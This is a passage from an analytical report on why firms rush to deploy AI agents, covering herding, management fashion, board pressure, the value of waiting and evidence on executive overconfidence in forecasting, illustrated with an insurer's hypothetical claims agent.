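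The theory fits AI adoption in one important respect, because firms announce their launches but keep their pilot results private. It can also explain why a firm would skip the assessment. Once Alder and Birch have adopted, no result from the insurer's small pilot can change the insurer's decision, so the pilot isn't worth paying for. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), notes that people copy more when private information is costly. A better pilot would be worth having, because if it gave the right answer nine times in ten, a bad result would cut the agent's chances from 80% to about 31%, and the insurer would reject the agent.

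The basic model fits poorly in other respects. It assumes that an option is worth the same to everyone, but an agent that suits Alder's claims department may do badly in another. It also assumes that nobody learns how earlier choices turned out, but Alder's unhappy customers may well complain in public. The best evidence for cascades comes from other settings. The 2021 review cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

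Cascades also break easily, because the run of adoptions rests on the evidence of about two pilots. If a regulator published one account of the agent failing, even one no more reliable than a single small pilot, the next insurer whose own pilot went badly would have evenly balanced evidence. It would then follow its pilot and refuse. A modest incident report can therefore do a lot of good if it reaches firms that are still deciding.

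Overconfidence works against this kind of copying. An executive who puts too much trust in her own pilot will act on its results even when most other firms have chosen differently, and later firms can then learn from her decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the 2021 review that this can improve the choices of everyone who comes after her. When many firms adopt the same system in the same year, their executives may be deferring to other people's judgement, so the pattern is poor evidence that they think too highly of their own.

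### Reputation and fashion

An executive may also copy others to protect her career. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who care about their standing in the job market can rationally mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Their model assumes that able managers tend to receive the same signals, so a manager who agrees with her peers looks able. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers would generally herd even without that assumption.

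Invented numbers show how strong this motive can be. Suppose the insurer's chief executive privately believes that claims agents have a 60% chance of failing, at her firm and its rivals alike. If she adopts along with everyone else and the agents fail, she has a 5% chance of losing her job, because nobody else saw it coming either. If she holds out and the agents succeed, the chance is 30%. Otherwise her job is safe. Her overall chance of losing her job is 0.6 × 5% = 3% if she adopts and 0.4 × 30% = 12% if she holds out, so she adopts even though she thinks the agents will probably fail.

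Her forecast could be accurate, but she launches because she is blamed more for being different than for being wrong, while the harm from the failure falls on the firm and its customers. This supports the explanation that the people who decide do not bear the losses. Banerjee draws the same distinction between the two theories. People in his model keep everything their choices earn, whereas Scharfstein and Stein's managers gain by convincing someone else that they are right.

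Sociologists have described a less calculated kind of imitation. DiMaggio and Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty model themselves on others that seem successful or legitimate. Staw and Epstein's *What Bandwagons Bring* (2000) adds March and Olsen's point that copying may simply be an easy way to find a solution when a technology is poorly understood. It also acknowledges that researchers have had trouble separating the two motives, because a firm that copies to look respectable behaves much like one that copies to save effort.

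When many firms copy the same practice for a while, it can become a management fashion, which is a shared but temporary belief that good managers now use a particular technique. In 1991 Abrahamson challenged the assumption that an innovation must benefit its adopters to spread, and in 1996 he compared the rise and fall of management techniques to a fashion cycle. Baskerville and Myers (2009) applied his theory to information systems.

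A company and its chief executive may benefit from adopting a fashionable technique even if it doesn't work. Staw and Epstein studied companies that had been linked in published reports to quality programmes, empowerment and teams, all popular at the time. These companies performed no better financially than others, but they were more admired, were rated as more innovative and better managed, and paid their chief executives more.

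Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, asked the same question about technology. He studied 109 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1994 and 2003, were on *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies, and had answered an annual survey about their technology budgets. He followed eight innovations that had each been fashionable for a time, including e-commerce, data warehousing and customer relationship management software. For each company, he counted how often its name appeared in articles that also mentioned an innovation whose popularity was rising, and recorded how much it had budgeted for such innovations. He then compared both measures with the company's later reputation, executive pay and financial returns.

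A 1% increase in mentions was associated with a 0.52% higher reputation score the following year, even if the company had not invested in the technology. Each $1 million invested was associated with a gain of 0.66 points on the ten-point reputation scale. That rate can't hold for large sums, since about $14 million would then lift a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. Chief executives were also paid more the next year, by about 0.27% for each 1% increase in mentions and about $45,000 for each $1 million invested, however well the company had performed.

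The companies themselves had to wait longer for a benefit. Mentions alone made no difference to financial performance. Companies that invested more than their peers performed worse in the following year but better by the third. Most of these technologies stayed in use, unlike quality circles, which many companies had dropped once they went out of fashion.

Wang's results fit the idea that executives benefit from following a fashion before their firms do. Executives received the extra pay in the year when performance dipped, so one who left after two years could have had the raise and gone before performance recovered. Executives also have a reason not to wait, because companies that adopted a technology after its popularity had peaked gained no reputation from it. But a good reputation can be valuable to the company too, and Wang concludes that following a fashion may be sensible if leaders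 understand the trade-off.

The study doesn't prove that fashion caused the raises. A well-run company might attract press coverage, admiration and generous pay, and comparing one year with the next only partly corrects for this. Wang also didn't measure harm to customers. An AI agent that tells policyholders their deadline has passed is a different kind of failure from a data warehouse that disrupts the accounts department for a year.

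Some firms may claim more AI than they have, because publicity alone seems to bring rewards. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes several forms of this exaggeration, such as relabelling an ordinary rules-based program as AI or advertising a service as fully autonomous while people do part of the work. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common these practices are. If they are widespread, copying other firms would be more dangerous. The example insurer might count Alder and Birch as two adoptions when Alder had adopted nothing and Birch's staff were checking every payment.

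### Pressure from boards and investors

The pressure to adopt AI quickly may come from the board more than from the chief executive. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) reports that 61% of chief executives agree that their boards are rushing AI transformation, though only 7% strongly agree. BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. More than half of the chief executives wanted their boards to better understand the gap between hype and reality, while some directors wanted their chief executives to be more ambitious.

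BCG attributes some of the boards' urgency to a fear of missing out among directors who know little about AI, but it has very little evidence for this. The supporting chart covers only directors who were "uncertain" of their AI knowledge, apparently 2% of the 274, or about five people. Their answers split 40%, 20% and 40%, which is consistent with five people dividing two, one and two.

The directors' answers also don't show that they rank themselves too highly against their peers. Three-quarters rated their knowledge as level with or ahead of their peers', but fewer than half put themselves ahead of most peers, and close to half of any group can be right about that. It is also unclear how many chief executives think their board overestimates what AI can replace. The share is more than a third in the report's text, but 63% in BCG's description of a chart in its press release.

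The survey compares opinions and, as The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out, can't establish whose is right. Some boards may have good reason to push a timid chief executive. Chief executives also have an interest in blaming someone else for the haste. BCG, which sells advice on AI, does not explain how it recruited the respondents, so the warning about impostors in executive surveys applies.

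The answers about performance reviews are more useful because they concern incentives. Chief executives believed that 35% of their evaluation depended on hitting targets for the return on AI, while directors put it at 27%. Even the lower figure gives a chief executive a strong reason to have an AI system running by the end of the year. A failure would reduce the return if it cost the company money, but might not affect it if it harmed only customers.

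A second survey found similar pressure. *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), a release from Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and governing AI, reports a Harris Poll of 900 chief executives in eight countries whose companies had more than $500 million in revenue. In the poll, 62% said their boards were pressing them for measurable results from AI, though the release elsewhere gives the worldwide figure as 67% and doesn't explain the difference. In the United States the share was 72%, up from 61% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 80% thought their jobs would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed.

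Among the same chief executives, the share confident about deploying AI agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, yet 83% planned to have agents in full production during 2026. If both figures describe the same people, at least 52% planned to deploy agents without being confident about doing so at scale (83 − 31 = 52). That counts against overconfidence as the main reason for their haste and fits pressure from boards or rivals much better. These were only plans, though, and some of the executives may since have changed their minds.

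Other answers in the survey suggest that firms are cautious rather than simply racing to adopt AI. Of the respondents, 65% worried more about investing too much and 35% about investing too little. About half had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation. In a separate survey of chief information officers, Dataiku reported that 85% had seen AI projects delayed or stopped because nobody could trace or explain how a system reached its results.

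Investors can put pressure on a company without knowing anything about its systems. Brandenburger et al. show in theory that a manager who cares about the current share price may make the choice the stock market expects, even when she has better information of her own. The market's prejudice can persist even if a great many informed firms face the same decision, and it wastes more information than herding among firms that maximise profit. If investors expect every insurer to have an AI agent, the chief executive may launch one despite a bad pilot. But this can't explain most of the haste BCG recorded, because 76% of its respondents came from private companies.

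### What waiting is worth

These pressures make waiting look costly, so a firm needs a way to compare the cost of waiting with the benefit. Suppose the claims agent has a 70% chance of working well and saving the insurer $2 million a year for five years, or $10 million in total. It has a 30% chance of failing badly and costing $15 million in wrong payments, compensation and repairs. Launching now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = $2.5 million on average, so a board that saw only this calculation would approve the launch.

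The insurer could instead spend a year finding out whether the agent works. If it does, the insurer launches a year late and saves $8 million instead of $10 million. If it doesn't, the insurer drops it and loses nothing. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 = $5.6 million, more than twice as much as launching now, only because it avoids the bad launch.

Waiting stops being worthwhile once the delay costs about $6.4 million, or more than three years of savings, because 0.7 × (10 − cost) then falls to 2.5. In general, the break-even cost is the loss from failure times the chance of failure, divided by the chance of success, which here is 15 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 6.4. The $10 million gain doesn't affect this cost, because the insurer gets it either way if the agent works. A larger gain therefore doesn't justify adopting sooner unless delay puts more of that gain at risk.

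Waiting helps only if the firm learns something. If the insurer waits a year without testing and then launches anyway, it still faces the bad case and has lost a year's savings, so the plan is worth only $1.1 million. An imperfect test can be enough to justify waiting. If the test passes every good agent, it needs to catch only about 31% of the bad ones for waiting to match an immediate launch. The insurer could spend up to $3.1 million on a perfect test.

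Small changes to the example can reverse the decision, and each of the four explanations for hasty deployment changes a different number.

| Change to the example | Launch now ($ millions) | Test for a year ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Executives believe the chance of failure is 5% | 8.75 | 7.6 |
| Competition raises the cost of delay to $7 million | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Customers bear $12 million of the $15 million loss | 6.1 | 5.6 |
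| The test catches only a fifth of bad agents | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The insurer launches immediately in every row below the first, but the remedies differ. If executives have underestimated the chance of failure, the true values are still 2.5 and 5.6, so better evidence would change their minds and make the firm $3.1 million better off. If customers bear most of the loss, better evidence wouldn't help, because the executives already know the odds. If competition makes delay expensive, launching early may be the firm's best choice, and only a change in what its rivals do would slow it down.

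Before anyone announces a launch date, a board should ask its executives to write down the chance of failure, the total loss if the system fails (including customers' losses), the cost of a year's delay, and how likely the planned test is to catch a bad agent. Executives who claim the firm can't afford to wait would then have to give a number, and the directors could ask which customers the firm expected to lose and to which competitors.

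### The case for going early

The strongest reason to hurry is that delay may cost far more than a year's savings. Moser (2011), in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return*, notes that an organisation that invests too late may lose customers to more innovative competitors, reducing its market share and returns. Customers who leave an insurer because claims take three weeks may not return when it installs an AI agent. If delay costs the insurer $3 million a year in lost customers for three years, as well as the $2 million of savings, the total is well past the break-even point.

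Firms also learn by using a technology. Staff find out which claims to give the agent, rewrite confusing policy documents, and get better at spotting its mistakes. The companies in Wang's study had a bad first year and a better third year. If that dip comes whenever a firm starts, waiting also delays the recovery. His study doesn't settle the matter, because he compared companies that invested more with those that invested less, not early adopters with late ones.

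Waiting may also benefit a firm, because later buyers can learn from other people's mistakes and will probably get a better product. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Early buyers sometimes choose badly. In Dataiku's survey of chief information officers, 74% regretted at least one major choice of AI supplier or platform from the previous 18 months. But if every firm waits for the others, nobody learns anything, so an early adopter that publishes its failures helps the whole industry.

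Some failures also appear only in use. Real customers phrase their questions unpredictably, lose their tempers, and discover that a certain wording gets them paid faster. Laboratory tests could miss all of this, even if they ran for another year. The insurer can learn about these failures only by putting the agent in front of customers.

That is a good argument for some early use, but the insurer could let the agent answer questions from a small share of customers while staff approve every payment. Suppose this trial captures half of the first year's savings, shows whether the agent is any good, and costs $1 million if it isn't. The trial is then worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = $6 million, more than either launching fully now or keeping the agent in the laboratory for a year.

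## Forecasting benefits and losses: the evidence on executive overconfidence

The example insurer's choice between launching its claims agent now and testing it for a year depended on a forecast of how likely the agent was to fail. How much a board should trust such a forecast depends partly on how well executives forecast in general. The best evidence comes from forecasts of the stock market and of firms' own sales, because researchers could compare thousands of them with what happened.

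### Ranges that are too narrow

Every quarter for ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American chief financial officers and other senior finance executives to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares (*Managerial Miscalibration*, 2013). The executives also gave a low figure and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the low one and a one-in-ten chance that it would rise above the high one. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so 36% of the time.

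The executives' 80% ranges should have been about 2.7 times as wide, assuming forecasting errors are normally distributed around zero. Under that assumption, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the forecast, while a range that contains the outcome only 36% of the time, as theirs did, extends just 0.47. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points, so they should have averaged about 39. That is close to the 42 points spanned by the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011. Centring the errors on zero is fair because returns fell below the executives' low figure about as often (30.5% of the time) as they rose above the high one (33.2%).

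Executives could have done better without predicting the market by copying the spread of past returns, but only about 3% gave a range that wide. They widened their ranges in turbulent periods, but not by enough, and in those quarters the ranges contained the actual return only 23% of the time. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges. The researchers asked one group how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it annually. More than half came within a year of the right answer, 20, and executives who missed by more were not noticeably more overprecise.

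The 13,300 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same figure. There were only 40 surveys, and the one-year periods they covered overlapped. Allowing for the overlap, the researchers put the standard error of the 36% hit rate at about 8 percentage points, so the rate is still far below 80%. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives they contacted replied, but a study of chief executives in Japan, which Ben-David and colleagues cite, found almost exactly the same hit rate.

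This is overprecision, and it can do damage even when the central forecast is right. Suppose the insurer's finance director expects the agent to save $2 million in its first year, with an 80% range of $1.5 million to $2.5 million, and the agent costs $1 million a year to run. Her figures imply a chance of about one in 200 that the savings won't cover the running costs. If her range is as overprecise as the average one in the survey, it should run from $0.65 million to $3.35 million, and the chance is about one in six. The board would then be considering a much riskier proposal, even though her best guess is still $2 million.

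Overconfidence distorts forecasts of losses more than forecasts of benefits, because estimates of failure rates can be wrong by a factor of ten. If the agent makes false statements about deadlines in one conversation in 10,000, those statements cost $100,000 a month. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. The monthly cost is then $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, which averages $370,000. The middle figure is the most reasonable single guess, but an executive who is certain of it underestimates the expected loss by nearly three-quarters.

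Executives' overprecision about the stock market appears to extend to their own projects. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked 331 executives for the expected return on their firms' new investments, again with a low and a high figure. The answers implied that returns would typically vary by about 5 percentage points, whereas listed companies' actual returns on invested capital had varied by more than 36. The comparison is rough, since the researchers never learned how the projects turned out. Still, executives who gave especially narrow ranges for the market tended to do the same for their own projects.

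There is less evidence that overprecise executives act differently. Firms whose finance chiefs gave unusually narrow ten-year ranges invested somewhat more. An increase of one standard deviation in a finance chief's overprecision was associated with extra investment worth 0.6% of the firm's assets, compared with average investment of 8.7%. One-year ranges had no clear link to investment. Investment also tended to rise after an overprecise finance chief arrived, but the firm may have chosen that person because it already planned to expand, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause. Overprecision can also lead to inaction, since an executive who is too sure that AI agents are useless will turn down a good one.

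### How slowly executives learn

Executives should widen their forecast ranges when outcomes keep falling outside them. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual executives through repeated surveys to see whether they did. After a miss, the average executive widened the next range by 2 percentage points, from a starting width of about 12. The historical spread in this study was about 41 points, so matching it at that rate would take about 14 misses. But the adjustments shrank as misses accumulated. Executives widened their ranges by 3 points after their first miss and, by the researchers' estimate, not at all after their ninth.

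After a miss, the quarter of executives with the narrowest initial forecast ranges, who most needed to learn from it, widened their ranges by only 3%, while the quarter with the widest ranges widened theirs by 24%. Boutros and colleagues show that someone who updated her beliefs correctly from a bad starting point would behave this way. If she is already sure that returns vary little, she sees one surprising year as a fluke, and each further year of experience makes her surer. In the surveys after mid-2011, the executives' ranges contained the outcome just 24% of the time.

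The same study separates overprecision from overestimation. The average forecast return and the average actual return were both about 5%. As a group, these executives were far too sure of their forecasts without being too optimistic about the market.

Executives can also learn more easily from stock market forecasts, because the result is known on a set date and nobody can dispute it. An insurer that deploys an AI agent has to separate the agent's savings from the effects of a mild winter, a new claims manager and a change in policy wording. Few firms launch enough agents for an executive to get nine forecasts wrong.

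### Forecasts of a firm's own sales

Finance chiefs may not have tried hard to forecast the S&P 500, because they gain little by doing it well. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) addressed this by paying businesses for accuracy. Over five years, they asked more than 6,000 American businesses to forecast the sales they would process through a large payments company in the next three months, then checked the forecasts against the company's records. Businesses earned a bonus, at first $25 and later as much as $400, if their forecast was within 10% of the true figure. Only 18% of forecasts were that close, and the average forecast was 16% too high. Businesses also underestimated the variance of their sales by about half.

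Half the variance means that a range should have been about 1.4 times as wide, because width is proportional to the square root of variance. This is much milder overconfidence than in the stock market forecasts, where the factor was 2.7. Most of these businesses were also tiny, with six employees on average, and the owner usually made the forecast. A survey cited by Bloom and colleagues found professional sales forecasters at 45% of firms with at least 500 employees, but at only 7% of those with fewer than ten. The example insurer employs actuaries, whose job is to estimate future claims, but they have decades of past claims to work from and nothing comparable for AI agents.

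The researchers then tried four remedies in randomised trials. Showing businesses their recent sales raised the share of accurate forecasts by about two percentage points. Practising forecasting and thinking through good and bad scenarios first had no measurable effect. The largest bonuses cut average optimism by about three-quarters, but each extra $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by less than one point, because most of the error was specific to each business. None of the gains lasted into later rounds.

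If a bonus of a few hundred dollars removes most of the optimism from a forecast, the owner can't have fully believed it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that owners may stay hopeful to motivate themselves, their staff or their investors. Similarly, a manager who writes a forecast for a business case usually wants the project approved. Some apparent overestimation may therefore be salesmanship, which belongs under incentives rather than mistaken beliefs in the four explanations of hasty deployment.

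Executives of larger firms forecast better, though far from perfectly. Yotzov and colleagues compared earlier forecasts from their panels with results a year later. When one firm's forecast of sales growth was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth was about 5 points higher on average. The researchers are reasonably reassured that the executives they surveyed know their own businesses. But if forecasts at every level were right on average, the difference in actual growth would have been the full 10 points. Either executives exaggerate how unusual their firm's year will be, or careless survey answers weakened the measured link between forecasts and results.

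### What stock options show about chief executives

Most research on overconfident chief executives infers overconfidence from their personal investments rather than their forecasts, following a method introduced by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate. Companies often pay chief executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price until a certain date. A chief executive already depends on the company for her salary and reputation, so a cautious one would cash in valuable options early and spread the money across other investments. The method classes her as overconfident if, for example, she can buy at $10, the shares trade at $14 or more, and she still holds the options in the year they expire.

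Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, found that chief executives who kept too much of their wealth in the company made investments that rose and fell more with the firm's available cash, as though they thought every project worthwhile but outside finance too expensive. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, estimated that the odds of buying another company were 65% higher under a chief executive classed as overconfident. If an ordinary chief executive has a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15% chance.

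However, *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) lists several other reasons a chief executive may keep her options. She may want to defer tax, mind risk less than most people, or have hedged her exposure in another way. The board may forbid her to exercise the options. She may know something good about the company that the market doesn't, in which case her confidence is justified. She may also be bad at working out when to exercise an option.

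Kaplan and colleagues examined what the measure captures using the results of a consulting firm's four-hour interviews with candidates for top jobs. Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 went on to run listed companies and could be matched with their option records. Only nine of the 67 counted as overconfident. Those nine had scored lower than the others on listening, openness to criticism, organisation, analytical skill and general ability. Psychological research has found some of these traits to be typical of overconfident people. The link between late exercise and investment also remained after the researchers allowed for ability, so they conclude that the measure captures something real, mixed with lower ability. This conclusion is tentative because the overconfident group was so small.

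Bayat raises a more damaging objection in *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence*. When the same chief executive moves to a company with different characteristics, her decisions about exercising options tend to change, but they should stay the same if they reflect a personality trait.

*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) used the same kind of options measure and found that firms led by chief executives classed as overconfident spent more on research. They also got more patents, and more citations to those patents, for a given research budget. These results held only in innovative industries. A chief executive who underrates the risks may take on worthwhile projects that a more cautious one would refuse. The evidence on bad acquisitions relies on the same kind of measure, so it would be inconsistent to reject one finding because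 of the measure and accept the other.

Option-holding is a limited measure of overconfidence about AI because it reflects a chief executive's belief about the company's share price. A chief executive could be too optimistic about the shares but judge accurately how often an AI claims agent pays the same claim twice. She could also exercise every option promptly and never ask how the agent had been tested. A willingness to take risks that helps a research department may not suit a claims department, because the company bears the loss when a patent proves worthless, whereas policyholders lose their payouts when a claims agent is faulty.

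### How a forecast inflates without vanity

Forecasts can be too high even when the people making them don't have an especially high opinion of themselves. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo described the inside view, in which a planner works from the details of the project, imagining the steps to completion and adding up the time and money, without asking how similar projects turned out.

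Their example was a team Kahneman had been on that was writing a school curriculum. The members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate, which was also between 18 and 30 months. The team finished after eight years.

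Part of the reason is that a plan can be much less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. Suppose the insurer's plan has six steps, including connecting the agent to the payments system, cleaning up the policy records and training the claims staff, and each has a 90% chance of success. The project manager considers them one at a time and is right to feel confident about each. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

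Choosing between projects inflates forecasts in another way. Suppose the insurer's departments propose ten AI projects, all of them actually worth nothing. Each department estimates its project's value honestly, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $1 million. If the insurer picks the project with the highest estimate, that project will, on average, look worth about $1.5 million. With 100 proposals, it would look worth about $2.5 million.

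Real proposals are not all worthless, but the estimate for the best-looking one is still inflated. If the proposals' true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1 million, the best-looking of ten will have an estimate of about $2.2 million and a true value of about $1.1 million. The insurer was right to choose it but will get only about half the value it expected. A finance department can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for all the proposals, halfway in this case and further if the estimates are less reliable.

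Selection makes overconfidence harder to detect because firms tend to choose projects whose benefits have been overestimated. A researcher who compared forecasts with results across many approved AI projects would therefore find the forecasts mostly too optimistic, even if no executive had a biased belief. A fairly inexpensive remedy is to have someone who had no part in the choice make a fresh estimate after a firm has chosen a project, without seeing the first estimate. Selection hasn't inflated this second estimate because it played no part in the choice. If second estimates are also too high across many projects, the cause is what people believe or what they want the board to hear.

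### What executives expect from AI

The average executive surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over the previous three years and expected it to add 1.4% over the next three. The forecast is roughly five times the past result, which looks like clear overestimation. Executives at American firms expected more, about 2.3%.

The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so nobody can tell whether their three-year forecasts were wrong until around the end of 2028. Many firms had only just begun to use AI. In Britain the share using it rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, and the time senior executives spent using it grew by about half. A gain that started that recently would hardly show up in a three-year average. The systems have also improved since then, so past results are a poor basis for either confirming or rejecting the forecasts.

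Most executives also expected less than the average. Sixty per cent predicted no effect on productivity, 25% predicted a gain below 5% and 12% a larger one. The researchers counted the small gains as 2.5% and the large ones as 7.5%, so the 12% who predicted larger gains account for more than half of the total. If executives are overestimating the gains, the error is probably concentrated in that group, whose firms are also the most likely to hand real work to AI.

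Executives used AI for an hour and a half a week, which gave them little first-hand experience to correct their forecasts. Most of that experience probably came from tasks where mistakes are obvious and do little harm, so they were unlikely to see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. American employees, who used AI slightly more, expected a productivity gain of only 0.9% at their firms, though it is not yet known whose forecast was closer.

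A second survey can be used to check whether executives' answers are consistent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 American financial executives how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees. If AI raises revenue by 1% and cuts staff by 0.4%, revenue per employee rises by about 1.4%, which would not match a reported 3% gain in output per worker. The gains implied by the executives' answers on revenue and staff averaged 0.6% for 2025, and in every sector the reported gains were larger than the implied ones.

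Baslandze and colleagues think the likely cause is delay. Staff get faster first, and revenue follows once the firm has reorganised around them, as happened with computers. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely matched the gains implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures are the same executives' forecasts, so the match shows only that they believe in the delay. If actual revenue still hasn't caught up in a few years, overestimation becomes the better explanation.

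Profits from AI have been slow to spread. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, however small, was flat at 37%. The survey doesn't show whether the other companies had expected benefits by now.

Since 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares those expectations with actual use. Businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had predicted, then briefly faster, and recently at about the predicted rate. The average error was within 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the study, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. An error of 2 points is large when only around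 one business in ten uses AI, but errors in both directions suggest ordinary uncertainty rather than a steady bias.

Predicting that the firm will buy something is easier than predicting what it will gain. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons that businesses using AI by 2019 gave for adopting it, such as automating tasks or widening the range of products, with later changes in output, staffing and productivity in the same industries. They often found no clear connection. The data cover whole industries, so they cannot show whether individual firms got what they wanted.

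Executives may also ask an AI system to help with the forecast, which could make it worse. *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article for *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked with colleagues became less optimistic, and their forecasts improved.

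Everyone in the experiment forecast Nvidia's share price, so the accuracy result rests on a single outcome. If the price had risen sharply, the optimists would have been more accurate. The change in confidence doesn't depend on the outcome in the same way, and it fits other evidence about language models. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), language models forecasting short-term share returns projected recent trends too far, were too optimistic and gave ranges that were too narrow. If the insurer's finance director asked a chatbot to check the savings forecast for the claims agent, its answer could be overconfident in the same way as hers. A sceptical colleague from the claims department would probably be more useful.

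### Forecasting from other people's projects

Kahneman and Lovallo proposed correcting the inside view by taking the outside view, which planners have since turned into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster first finds a group of finished projects similar to the proposed one. She starts from the full distribution of their outcomes, not just the average, as if she knew nothing else about her own project. She then adjusts for differences between her project and the others, but only where she has evidence for them.

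Past IT projects are a usable reference class for the cost of installing software. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 of them and found that the average project cost 27% more than planned. Nearly all the risk came from the one in six projects that overran their budgets by 200% on average and their schedules by almost 70%. If both cost figures are simple averages, the other projects came in about 8% under budget on average.

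Suppose the insurer has budgeted $1 million to connect the agent to its claims and payments systems. On this record, it should expect to spend about $1.27 million and ask whether it could survive spending $3 million, because the chance of an overrun on roughly that scale is one in six. A project manager who has seen four ordinary projects finish on budget has learned very little about these large overruns. The figures are only a starting point, because they come from conventional IT projects, mostly larger and older than an AI agent on a hosted model.

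A reference class is much harder to find for AI projects, even though several failure rates are widely quoted. RAND's 2024 report on the root causes of AI project failure is usually cited for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND attributed that figure to "some estimates" and didn't measure it. For its own research, it interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. Those interviews are useful for writing a checklist, but they can't supply a failure rate.

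S&P Global's 2025 survey found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier, and that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before they reached production. Whether these figures are bad news depends on why the projects were dropped. An insurer that drops a claims agent because a trial showed it misstates deadlines has done what a careful firm should do, yet its project counts as a failure, while the same agent released without a trial would count as a success.

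The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, which stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The number seems to come from a count of organisations at successive stages. About 60% had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes the 40% that never looked and the 40% that looked but didn't run a pilot. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75% (15 / 20). For general-purpose chatbots, the report's figures were 50% piloting and 40% succeeding, so four in five organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The evidence was also slight, consisting of a few dozen interviews, a survey of 153 leaders and a reading of public announcements.

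| Figure | What it counts | Would a bad agent dropped after a pilot count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, more than 80% | Other people's estimates of failed AI projects | Unclear |
| S&P Global, 42% | Companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives | Yes, towards the company's total |
| S&P Global, 46% | Proofs of concept scrapped before production | Yes |
| MIT NANDA, 95% | Organisations without a marked benefit, including those that never ran a pilot | Yes |

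These figures all measure whether the firm got its money's worth. An agent that saves $2 million a year and wrongly turns away five customers a month would count as a success in any of them. The insurer's board can use them to discount a forecast of savings, but not to estimate how much harm the agent will do.

The insurer's own history may be a better reference class than any of these. Suppose its last dozen automation projects, of any kind of technology, delivered 60% of the promised savings on average, with all but the best and worst falling between nothing and 110%. The forecast savings from the agent would then drop from the promised $2 million to $1.2 million, with a range from zero to $2.2 million. At a running cost of $1 million a year, the agent is still worth considering but no longer an obvious bargain. A dozen projects is a small sample, and the claims department will object that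 AI is different. If it is right, it should be able to say which of the earlier projects' problems the agent avoids.

A board can apply this kind of correction without persuading anyone to be humbler, which helps because the finance chiefs barely widened their ranges after years of misses and training did not improve the business owners' forecasts. The finance department can widen every range by a fixed factor, based on how often the firm's past ranges contained the actual outcome, and adjust every savings estimate towards what earlier projects delivered. This requires a record of the savings and losses each sponsor forecast on the day of approval, kept where the sponsor can't change it.

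## Buying a system: what the seller's evidence leaves out

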